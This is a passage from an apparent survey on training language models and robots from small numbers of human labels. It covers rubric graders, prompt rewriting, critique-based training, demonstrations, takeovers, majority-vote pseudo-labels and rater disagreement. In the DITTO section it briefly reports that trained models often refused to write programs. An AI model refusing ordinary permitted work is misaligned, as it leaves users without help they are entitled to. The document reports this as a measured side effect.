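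Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The same model supplied the feedback and the final scores, so the results measure how well a grader can learn one model's judgements, including its mistakes. When that model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Human experts would also disagree with one another, which would make the grader's task harder.

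### Rubrics from 70 comparisons

Other researchers have built graders from far fewer labels, but have mostly tested them on fixed sets of answers, where no policy can learn to exploit them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted a rubric from 70 comparisons without training any weights. A language model reads each comparison and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. It then judges the pair by those criteria and revises them, up to ten times, until its judgement matches the original choice.

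The result is a large pool of overlapping criteria. To thin it out, the software represents each criterion as a vector, so that similar criteria point in similar directions, and picks the set with the highest coding rate:

```
coding rate = 1/2 × ln det( I + EᵀE / (ε² × m) )
```

Here E holds the vectors of the m chosen criteria, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. With vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. An exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Xie and colleagues processed ten comparisons at a time and stopped after seven batches, when new criteria no longer raised the rate. The final rubric has about 60 criteria under five headings.

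They then measured how often different graders picked the better answer, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Grader | Comparisons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | None | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, examples in the prompt | 5 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric from human choices | 70 | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric from GPT-4's scores | 70 | 84.4% |
| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 82.0% |

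Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But Qwen3-8B with no labels was already about as accurate as the reward model, so the 70 comparisons added only 2.8 points. Another Skywork reward model, built on Llama, reached 90.9%, well above any rubric-based grader. The lower score with examples in the prompt fits Ye and Benton's finding that examples helped less than rubrics.

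Xie and colleagues also used the rubric for training. They labelled pairs of answers with it and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimisation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the model's style-corrected win rate rose from 42.8% to 57.0%. A model trained with labels from a Skywork reward model reached 50.3%. Without the style correction, the Skywork version was slightly ahead, at 55.1% to 54.2%, which suggests that the rubric rewarded length and formatting less than the Skywork model did. The figures for the other models come from an earlier paper, so small differences may not mean much.

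Wrong labels could be a particular problem for this method. If a person picked the worse answer by mistake, the model keeps revising its criteria until they agree with the wrong label. The selection step offers little protection, because it favors criteria that differ from the others, regardless of how many comparisons support them.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses people's labels to decide how much each criterion should count, so any single label can do less damage. It needs about 80 human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes 17 ways of grading the task, and the system adds promising candidates from a library of 48 existing measures. A regression then gives the most weight to the measures that best predict the human ratings.

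The benefit depended on the task and the model. For product descriptions, with only 100 human ratings in the whole dataset, the combined grader's rank correlation with people was 0.38, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-32B, given only the original instructions for human raters, reached 0.27. A small language model fine-tuned directly on the ratings reached 0.05, which shows how poorly ordinary training works with so few labels. On chatbot helpfulness, the combined grader barely beat the plain Qwen grader, at 0.34 against 0.33. With GPT-4o-mini in place of Qwen, the combined grader's correlation on travel planning was slightly negative. Ryan and colleagues also report that optimising an AI system with such a grader worked as well as using a verifiable reward.

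*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses no written criteria. It labels the remaining comparisons with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe needed only 500 labels, yet in a test with four human judges, one training method did better with the probe's labels than with 50,000 original labels. Direct preference optimisation, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, did worse with the probe's labels than with the originals, but clearly better than with random labels.

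### Rubrics during training

Later work uses rubrics as rewards in longer training runs, usually with more labels. *C2* (2026) uses 5,000 comparisons from a dataset that GPT-4 scored to train a grader to work with rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, this grader is about as accurate as one that relies on rubrics written by a model four times as large. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends rubric extraction to models that generate images. A judge that takes images as input uses the rubric to choose between two outputs, and the policy receives a fixed positive reward for the chosen one and a fixed negative reward for the other.

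A fixed rubric may not cover the faults that appear as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares responses during training and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

*Autorubric* (2026) used about 3,000 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, an average of 7.4 for each of 402 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash checked a small Qwen model's responses against them. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. On 81 test prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Most of the improvement was in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

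### Rewriting the policy's prompt

Written feedback can also improve the policy without a grader in between. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, leave the model's weights unchanged and rewrite its prompt:

1. The model attempts a small batch of tasks with the current prompt.
2. An evaluator returns a score for each attempt and a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
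3. A language model reads the attempts and explanations and proposes a better prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates, and the system tests it on a separate validation set.

The system chooses which prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each scores best. When it always revised the prompt with the highest average score, it soon stopped finding better prompts.

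With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 45.2% to 54.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, and only 79 to 737 produced feedback that it learned from. GRPO did better on competition maths, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

These experiments mostly used reference answers and other material for automatic scoring as labels, so they do not show that people could supply the feedback at this scale. Agrawal and colleagues note that the method can also use written explanations from human graders. Ye and Benton tried a similar method on their fuzzy tasks with hundreds to thousands of expert judgements. It recovered 25% of the gap for Haiku and none of it for the story task. A likely reason is that GEPA's best results came from teaching the model a procedure, such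 as searching for the facts that an earlier search had missed, and good fiction is harder to reduce to instructions.

### Training on a hundred critiques

The best-known result with a small number of human critiques comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A language model used each comment to write 20 revised summaries, and the software kept the one whose text was most similar to the comment. The researchers then trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

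Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on revisions to those by the posts' authors 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained on unrevised summaries. When the two models were compared directly, judges preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time. With only 100 test posts, the standard error was 5 points, so the evidence for an advantage was weak.

The result did not replicate with other people's comments. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries. A model trained using 100 of these comments wrote worse summaries than the model that had written the originals. The researchers think this was mainly because their own earlier comments had often described what the improved summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied. The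 similarity test, which had worked on the researchers' comments, was now no better than picking a revision at random, so they had a language model choose the revision instead.

Trained on all 5,000 comments, the model beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that wrote the original summaries and 28.9% for a model trained on 5,000 human summaries. The human summaries used for comparison were considerably better than the Reddit authors' own, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 51%. Using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries raised its win rate to 50.8%.

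Part of the improvement didn't depend on the comments. Judges preferred the revision to the original 64% of the time when the model had the comment and 59% of the time when it revised without feedback. Models were also much worse at using feedback then. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time, and smaller ones less than 10%.

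### From a comment to individual words

Newer models follow feedback much better, and researchers have used this ability to turn a comment into a signal for each word of a response. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the policy writes a response and receives written feedback. The same model then reads the feedback and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token:

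```
token's advantage = ln( probability with feedback / probability without )
```

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, the comma's advantage is -1.79. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.5 to 0.55, its advantage is only +0.10. Training therefore discourages the extra words and leaves the answer almost unchanged. GRPO would give every token in the reply the same advantage.

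On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the rollouts. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, none of it written by people.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model attempts a task, reads the critique and tries again. One version of the method then trains it to produce the revised answer without the critique. The other trains it to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

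The version that learns from revisions needs a suitable baseline. Suppose a quarter of the initial attempts succeed and every revision does. If the algorithm compares the revisions only with one another, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the initial attempts, which gives each revision an advantage of 0.75.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
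|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Learning from revisions worked less well when the critique contained only a verdict on whether the previous answer was correct, so the explanations helped. But the critic was a much stronger model than the one being trained, and some of the improvement may come from knowledge the critic passed on.

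The form of the critique matters too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared different kinds of feedback from a fixed critic model. Step-by-step critiques of the model's reasoning outperformed GRPO with a pass/fail reward by 16.1 percentage points and showing the model a reference solution by 5.3. They changed the model's behaviour mainly where its reasoning had gone wrong. A reference solution may take a different route from the model's, which makes the error harder to locate.

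These methods need feedback on new rollouts throughout training, which is more than people could write on a small budget. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gets human feedback without annotators by using the follow-up messages people send to chatbots. It applies the token-by-token method to about 50,000 of these messages from 14,000 real conversations. Many such messages contain a complaint or a correction, and irrelevant messages should hardly change the model's probabilities.

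Training mostly produced small improvements. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The conversations were with older OpenAI models, so the users were commenting on responses that the Qwen models had not written.

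## Demonstrations, corrections and data borrowed from other tasks

People can teach a policy by doing the task themselves or by taking over when the policy goes wrong, without judging its finished outputs. A team can also reuse existing labels for other tasks or other people, or train on unlabeled problems. Each method makes up for missing labels with an assumption, and works only as well as that assumption holds.

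| Source of information | Assumption that replaces the missing labels |
|---|---|
| A few demonstrations | The person's work is better than anything the policy produces |
| Takeovers during training | The person acts better than the policy would have |
| Comparisons that only guide exploration | The software can recognise the goal when the policy reaches it |
| Labels for other tasks | The new reward is a variation on the old ones |
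| Labels from other people | The new person's tastes resemble theirs |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | The most common answer is usually right |

### One demonstration, many comparisons

If a person's own email is better than anything the policy would write, it beats every attempt the policy makes at the same email. One demonstration then provides as many comparisons as the policy can write attempts. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, use this idea to train a language model on fewer than ten demonstrations. Their method, DITTO, has four steps:

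1. The model trains briefly on the demonstrations by imitation.
2. It writes several new attempts at each demonstrated task.
3. The software ranks the demonstrations above the newest attempts, and newer attempts above older ones.
4. The model trains on pairs from this ranking with direct preference optimisation, then returns to step 2. About 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against a new attempt, 20% set one against an older attempt, and 10% set attempts from different rounds against each other.

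With seven demonstrations and ten attempts at each, one round gives 70 comparisons in which a demonstration ranks above an attempt. Four rounds give 280, plus 4,200 possible pairs of attempts from different rounds. All the information these pairs contain about the person comes from the seven demonstrations and the assumed ranking, but DITTO uses them to make the model's usual phrasing less likely, in addition to making the demonstrations more likely as imitation does.

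Shaikh and colleagues tested this on 20 authors, using seven pieces of writing and a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the real author. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the others.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| Imitation alone | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
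| Mistral with the demonstrations in its prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |

The result also held with human judges. Sixteen people each supplied four emails, mostly by editing drafts from GPT-4, and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, compared with 55.5% for imitation and 46.9% for GPT-4 using a prompt written by the participant. Many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, yet they apparently found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it.

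Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Going from one demonstration to three raised the win rate by 11.9% in relative terms, and going on to seven brought the total improvement to 15.4%. One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons between Mistral's outputs, to test whether comparisons could replace demonstrations. Training on all 500 worked less well than DITTO did with four demonstrations from the same person. The comparisons had poor coverage, because neither output in a typical pair resembled what the person would have written. The test involved only one person, who had helped to design the method.

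The assumed ranking becomes less accurate as the policy improves, because training treats an attempt as worse than the demonstration even when it is just as good. Performance declined after more than six rounds, which Shaikh and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The trained models also lost some general skills and often refused to write programs. Switching off the small add-on that held the new weights restored these skills. The method needs a model that can already follow instructions, since a handful of demonstrations can't teach both that skill and a personal style.

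### Taking over from a robot

Demonstrations show a robot how to do a task correctly, but rarely how to recover from a mistake. A person who watches the robot learn can take over when it gets into trouble, which supplies examples from the situations that its policy reaches. The timing of a takeover suggests that the robot was doing badly, and the person's actions suggest what to do instead.

The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It starts from demonstrations and stores people's corrections alongside the robot's own attempts. It trains on all this data while the physical robot practises, using an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

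Later systems try to learn more from each correction or to need fewer corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations per task and adds corrections a person makes with a hand controller. It uses the person's actions to shape the robot's estimates of which nearby actions are good. Its five test tasks include precision assembly and handling soft objects. *Res-HIL* (2026) freezes a policy trained by imitation and learns only small adjustments to it. When a person takes over, their actions serve as examples for these adjustments, and the timing of the takeover affects the reward.

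*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses another model for most of the supervision. This model detects when the robot is exploring unproductively and steers it back towards more promising states. Compared with leading earlier systems, the method reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

*π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) combined demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts to improve a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. The model receives an estimate of each action's advantage as an extra input, so it can learn from poor attempts without copying them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's completions per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robots folded laundry in real homes and made espresso on a professional machine.

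These systems benefit from corrections that are often not very good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience controlling robots remotely were asked to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If a learner assumed that the person's action was always better, each correction would give it between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information about which action was better. This calculation ignores how much better or worse each action was, so a few very good corrections could still help a lot.

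People in the same study tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, so the timing of a takeover may be a more reliable signal than the action that follows it. *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance instead of as actions to copy. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections to humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are especially hard to control remotely.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), which tolerates labelling mistakes because it uses human labels only to guide exploration. People compare two states and say which is closer to the goal. A model fitted to their answers selects a promising state, and the robot returns there to explore further. The policy learns from the robot's own attempts, each of which is a correct example of how to reach the state it ended in. A wrong comparison therefore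 wastes time by sending the robot to explore in a poor place, but it doesn't train the policy toward the wrong goal. This protection requires a goal that the software can specify as a state, so it would not help with a task like writing a good story.

### Starting from the rewards of other tasks

A reward model for opening doors might need fewer labels if it has already learned about windows and drawers. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, apply this idea with meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. They look for the starting weights that minimise

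```
total error = sum over old tasks of
              error( start - step size × gradient on that task )
```

The expression in brackets is the set of weights after a short round of training on one task's comparisons. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the error of the starting weights themselves, which tends to produce a compromise between the tasks. If half the old tasks reward opening something and half reward closing it, the compromise may score the two equally. Meta-learning is meant to find starting weights that a few answers can shift towards either one.

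Training on the new task then works much like ordinary training from comparisons, except that each time a person answers more questions, the software resets the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it again to all the answers so far. A version that kept training the reward model without resetting it did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 25 variations of each task and 6,000 comparisons per variation. All 1.5 million comparisons were labelled automatically from known rewards. On six new tasks, their method needed 200 to 2,500 simulated comparisons, a twentieth as many as an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. It succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the new tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same reduced number of comparisons.

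One experienced user then trained policies with real answers:

| Task | Comparisons, including skipped ones | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a two-jointed arm | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Closing a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Closing a door | 100 | about 1 hour |

These are among the few policies trained with tens of human comparisons. Tens were enough largely because the new tasks were close to the old ones. In the first two tasks, only the position of the goal changed from one task to the next, so the answers had to determine just two coordinates. A simulated running robot needed only about 100 comparisons when the tasks differed in a single number, the target speed. Sweeping an object into a hole, which was a new kind of task for the reward model, took 2,500 comparisons.

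Pretraining on earlier tasks can also hinder learning on a new one. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into the door. PEBBLE, which had no pretraining, made some progress this way, while the pretrained reward model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a very different task.

The method also produced questions that people couldn't answer. It chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and the two clips in a pair often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such questions, and for the door-closing and window-closing tasks they chose half of all pairs at random. When four people trained the two-jointed arm with 48 comparisons each, performance began to fall once less than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

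Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real arm. In the reaching task, their method averaged about 6 cm from the target, compared with 11 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. This was a clear improvement, but the average was still outside their 2.5 cm threshold for success.

### Learning one person's taste from other people's

The same approach can adapt a language model to an individual by treating each person as a separate task. Each user provides only a few comparisons, so a separate reward model for each would overfit, while one model for everybody would miss individual tastes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning to find shared starting weights for the reward model that can be adapted to a new user with a few of their choices.

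The possible saving is large if people differ in only a few ways. Suppose earlier users' labels reveal five dimensions along which tastes vary. By the square-root formula, 50 comparisons would locate a new person with an error of about 0.32, ignoring constants. Estimating 4,000 weights from the same 50 comparisons would give an error of 8.9, which is useless. But someone whose tastes differ along a dimension missing from the earlier labels would get a reward model that fits other people better. DITTO avoids this risk because it uses no one else's labels, but the person has to write something instead of just choosing.

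### When the model's answers vote

For problems with a definite answer, a model can generate its own pseudo-labels, usually by majority voting. The policy answers an unlabelled problem several times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and each rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1. Independent mistakes tend to produce different answers, so an answer that recurs is more likely to be right.

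Voting fails when the mistakes are not independent. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15, the vote selects 12.

| | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reference answer | -0.77 | +1.29 |
| Majority vote | +0.77 | -1.29 |

The vote exactly reverses the update. Training makes the answer 12 more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that if the majority answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely, its share approaches 100% whether or not it is right. For example, a wrong answer that starts with a 40% share would pass 95% after five rounds if each round doubled its odds.

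The researchers saw the same sharpening with a related reward for confidence. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, and its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its first answer. When they used majority voting on 17,000 problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained with correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy began to fall after about 1,000 steps.

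*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced the decline to wrong pseudo-labels. The share of correct pseudo-labels was already falling before performance dropped sharply, and removing the wrong ones kept training stable. The researchers used reference answers to identify the wrong ones, so the experiment shows the cause but does not offer a remedy.

Mistakes can also spread between problems. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), training on different problems pushes the model partly in a shared direction, and this coupling can turn separate errors into a general collapse. In the paper's simulations, the number of problems needed to cause a collapse falls with the square of the coupling's strength, so doubling the strength cuts the number to about a quarter. This helps explain why self-generated rewards are safer on small sets of problems.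 Simulated models that started confident never collapsed.

### Adding a few reference answers

Simply mixing a small labelled set with unlabelled problems graded by majority vote helps very little, even though reference answers don't change as the model becomes more confident and so might keep the votes accurate. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 1,000 labelled problems and reached an average of 39.4% on six maths benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with majority voting gave 39.2%.

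Their own method uses the labelled problems to decide which majority votes to trust. During training, it tracks the share of rollouts on each problem that match the reference answer, or the majority answer if the problem is unlabelled. On labelled problems this share tends to rise as the model learns. The method trains on an unlabelled problem if its curve has a high cosine similarity to the average curve for labelled problems. If the labelled average goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, a problem that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999. One that stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.93, so the method is less likely to use it.

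| Training data | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

The unlabelled problems therefore helped almost as much as 3,000 more labels. The larger TraPO run scored lower than training on all 45,000 labels on two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC, although Yang and colleagues state that it scored higher on every benchmark. The labelled maths problems were still useful when the unlabelled problems came from other fields. With 1,000 of each, TraPO came within a point of training with labels for all 2,000.

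*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with TraPO's, found that TraPO was using only about 12% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answer was right. A problem's curve can fluctuate for harmless reasons, which leads TraPO to reject the problem. GeoMin instead uses the model's internal activations at the end of each rollout. After 100 steps of training on labelled problems alone, the activations of correct and incorrect rollouts point in noticeably different directions. GeoMin accepts a vote if the majority's activations resemble those of correct labelled rollouts and the minority's resemble those of incorrect ones. It accepted 88.5% of the reliable votes, and 89.5% of the votes it accepted were right.

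With labels for 10% of the problems, GeoMin raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 29.5% to 47.9% on the same six benchmarks. With labels for 1%, it reached 44.2%. Training with every label reached 46.7%, but this doesn't show that fewer labels are better, because GeoMin also gives extra weight to labelled problems on which right and wrong rollouts are hard to tell apart. Majority voting with no labels reached 42.7%, achieving about three-quarters of the improvement from full labelling.

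A team that can choose which problems to label should pick those where the vote harms training most. Wang and colleagues measure this harm as the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the reference answer. In the example with answers 12 and 15, the distance is 5.7. If all eight answers had been wrong, with the same five agreeing, it would be 2.8, because the reference answer would give every rollout an advantage of zero. Correcting a vote is therefore most valuable when a minority of the rollouts are right.

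The model improved more when the researchers used the reference answers to find and correct the votes with the largest distances than with any other rule they tried. Correcting randomly chosen wrong votes did not prevent collapse, so careful selection seems to matter more here than in comparisons between a policy's own responses. For practical use, they trained two small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and how large the distance would be. The software requests labels for the worst cases and discards the other doubtful ones. With labels for 20% of the problems, this consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to full labelling.

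All of these voting methods need answers that a program can compare, and they still use many labels. The smallest labelled set in Yang and colleagues' main experiments had 1,000 problems, and it is unclear whether fifty reference answers would be enough to tell which votes to trust.

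## How often human labels are wrong or inconsistent

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot responses, or one person compares it twice, the answers typically match 55% to 80% of the time. Some mismatches are random mistakes, which average out over many labels. Others come from differences in taste, questions on which the person had no opinion, or errors that most raters share.

| Kind of noise | Example | Do more labels average it out? |
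|---|---|---|
| Slips | Clicking on the wrong response | Yes, if people slip independently and less than half the time |
| One person's inconsistency over time | Scoring the same response 87 and later 54 | The random part, yes; a consistent pull from the wording or layout, no |
| Different values or tastes | One person wants a short answer, another a detailed one | No; they only measure the split more precisely |
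| Answers without an opinion | Scoring a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Only if the answers are random; irrelevant cues may push them all the same way |
| Tasks beyond the rater | Approving a program with a well-hidden bug | No; they make the error look more certain |

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose each rater picks the worse response 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among five raters is then wrong only 6% of the time. Now suppose that a wrong answer sounds so confident that 62% of raters prefer it to the right one. A vote among five picks the wrong answer 72% of the time, and a vote among 101 does so 99% of the time. Voting also uses up labels, since a team with fifty labels could compare only ten pairs if each pair needed five votes.

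Large datasets average out random variation well. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But this test cannot detect an error that everyone makes, because the error appears in both halves.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gives an example of a shift in scores shared across raters. It used responses from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback on language models from 1,500 people. New raters who read the responses gave scores within half a point of the original ones on average, while those who heard them read aloud scored them about 7 points higher. With more listeners, researchers could measure this shift more precisely, but they would not remove it.

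### The same person asked twice

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask a person the same question again, but few preference datasets include repeated questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

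If a person has a settled preference and gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, independently, the two answers match with probability

```
match = (1 - e)² + e²
```

A match rate of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. The implied error rate is 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These estimates are rough because the match rate, based on 75 comparisons, could be off by about 11 points either way, and some people may have changed their answer to "about the same" instead of switching sides. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences, which were 291 of the 821 usable judgements. They had already removed 151 others for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and similar problems.

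Scores are also only moderately stable over long periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rescored a set of images after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the annotator had become more critical with practice. If so, averaging the two rounds would mix an old standard with a new one.

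People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with others. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in the reverse order. Every repeat was within one point of the original. The test is lenient, since two random ratings would pass it about half the time, but random raters would not pass it every time. Agreement between annotators was much lower, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale like kappa's.

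### Two people, one pair

Most published figures measure how often people agree with each other. These figures are hard to compare because some studies let raters declare a tie, which gives them more ways to disagree.

- *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts, with ties allowed.
- *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per item and found 67.0% agreement on average. Across its 11 kinds of task, the figure ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%.
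- *UltraFeedback* (2023), whose own labels come from GPT-4, checked 400 pairs with three people. They agreed with one another roughly 55–58% of the time, where random answers would agree 33% of the time.
- For HH-RLHF, a widely used early dataset from Anthropic, researchers agreed with the annotators on 63% of comparisons.

Many HH-RLHF pairs have no single right answer, so 63% agreement doesn't translate directly into an error rate. If every pair did have one right answer, and everyone erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about a quarter of the time. That error rate reduces the information in fifty comparisons from 50 bits to about 9.

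Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several judgements per pair of responses. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

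| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the causes are differences in taste or in how people read the request. Even the errors don't always mean a rater was careless, because people may notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are approximate.

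More labels cannot settle this kind of disagreement. If 60% of people prefer the longer answer, a thousand labels will measure that share accurately, but a policy trained on the majority's choice will still give the other 40% answers they like less. Knowing who gave each label can help. *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of people's judgements of how harmful various prompts are, reports that models adapted to individual raters predicted their ratings significantly better than models of the consensus did, so part of what looks like noise in the pooled data is predictable.

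### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy unless there is some reason to think that their errors are independent. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% of pairs, while two who are right only 60% of the time but always make the same mistakes agree on every pair. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure, which could mean that they are more accurate or that they share biases.

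Filtering can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, far above the 0.27 and 0.39 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each pair received three to five judgements. The team kept the three that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two steps on the preference scale. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering. Because the kappa covers only the judgements they kept, it is weak evidence of how often a new annotator would agree.

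Filtering out judgements is useful when they are mistakes, but it hides disagreement when they reflect a minority taste, and it can remove the one person who noticed an error that most raters missed. Testing the accuracy of labels requires something more reliable to compare them with, such as a measured fact or a slower expert review. For *AlignDiff* (2023), which trains simulated robots to move in different styles, the researchers could check crowdworkers' judgements of speed and height against the simulator. Annotators agreed well on concrete attributes like these but less well on how human the movement looked, which the simulator cannot measure.

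### Answers without an opinion

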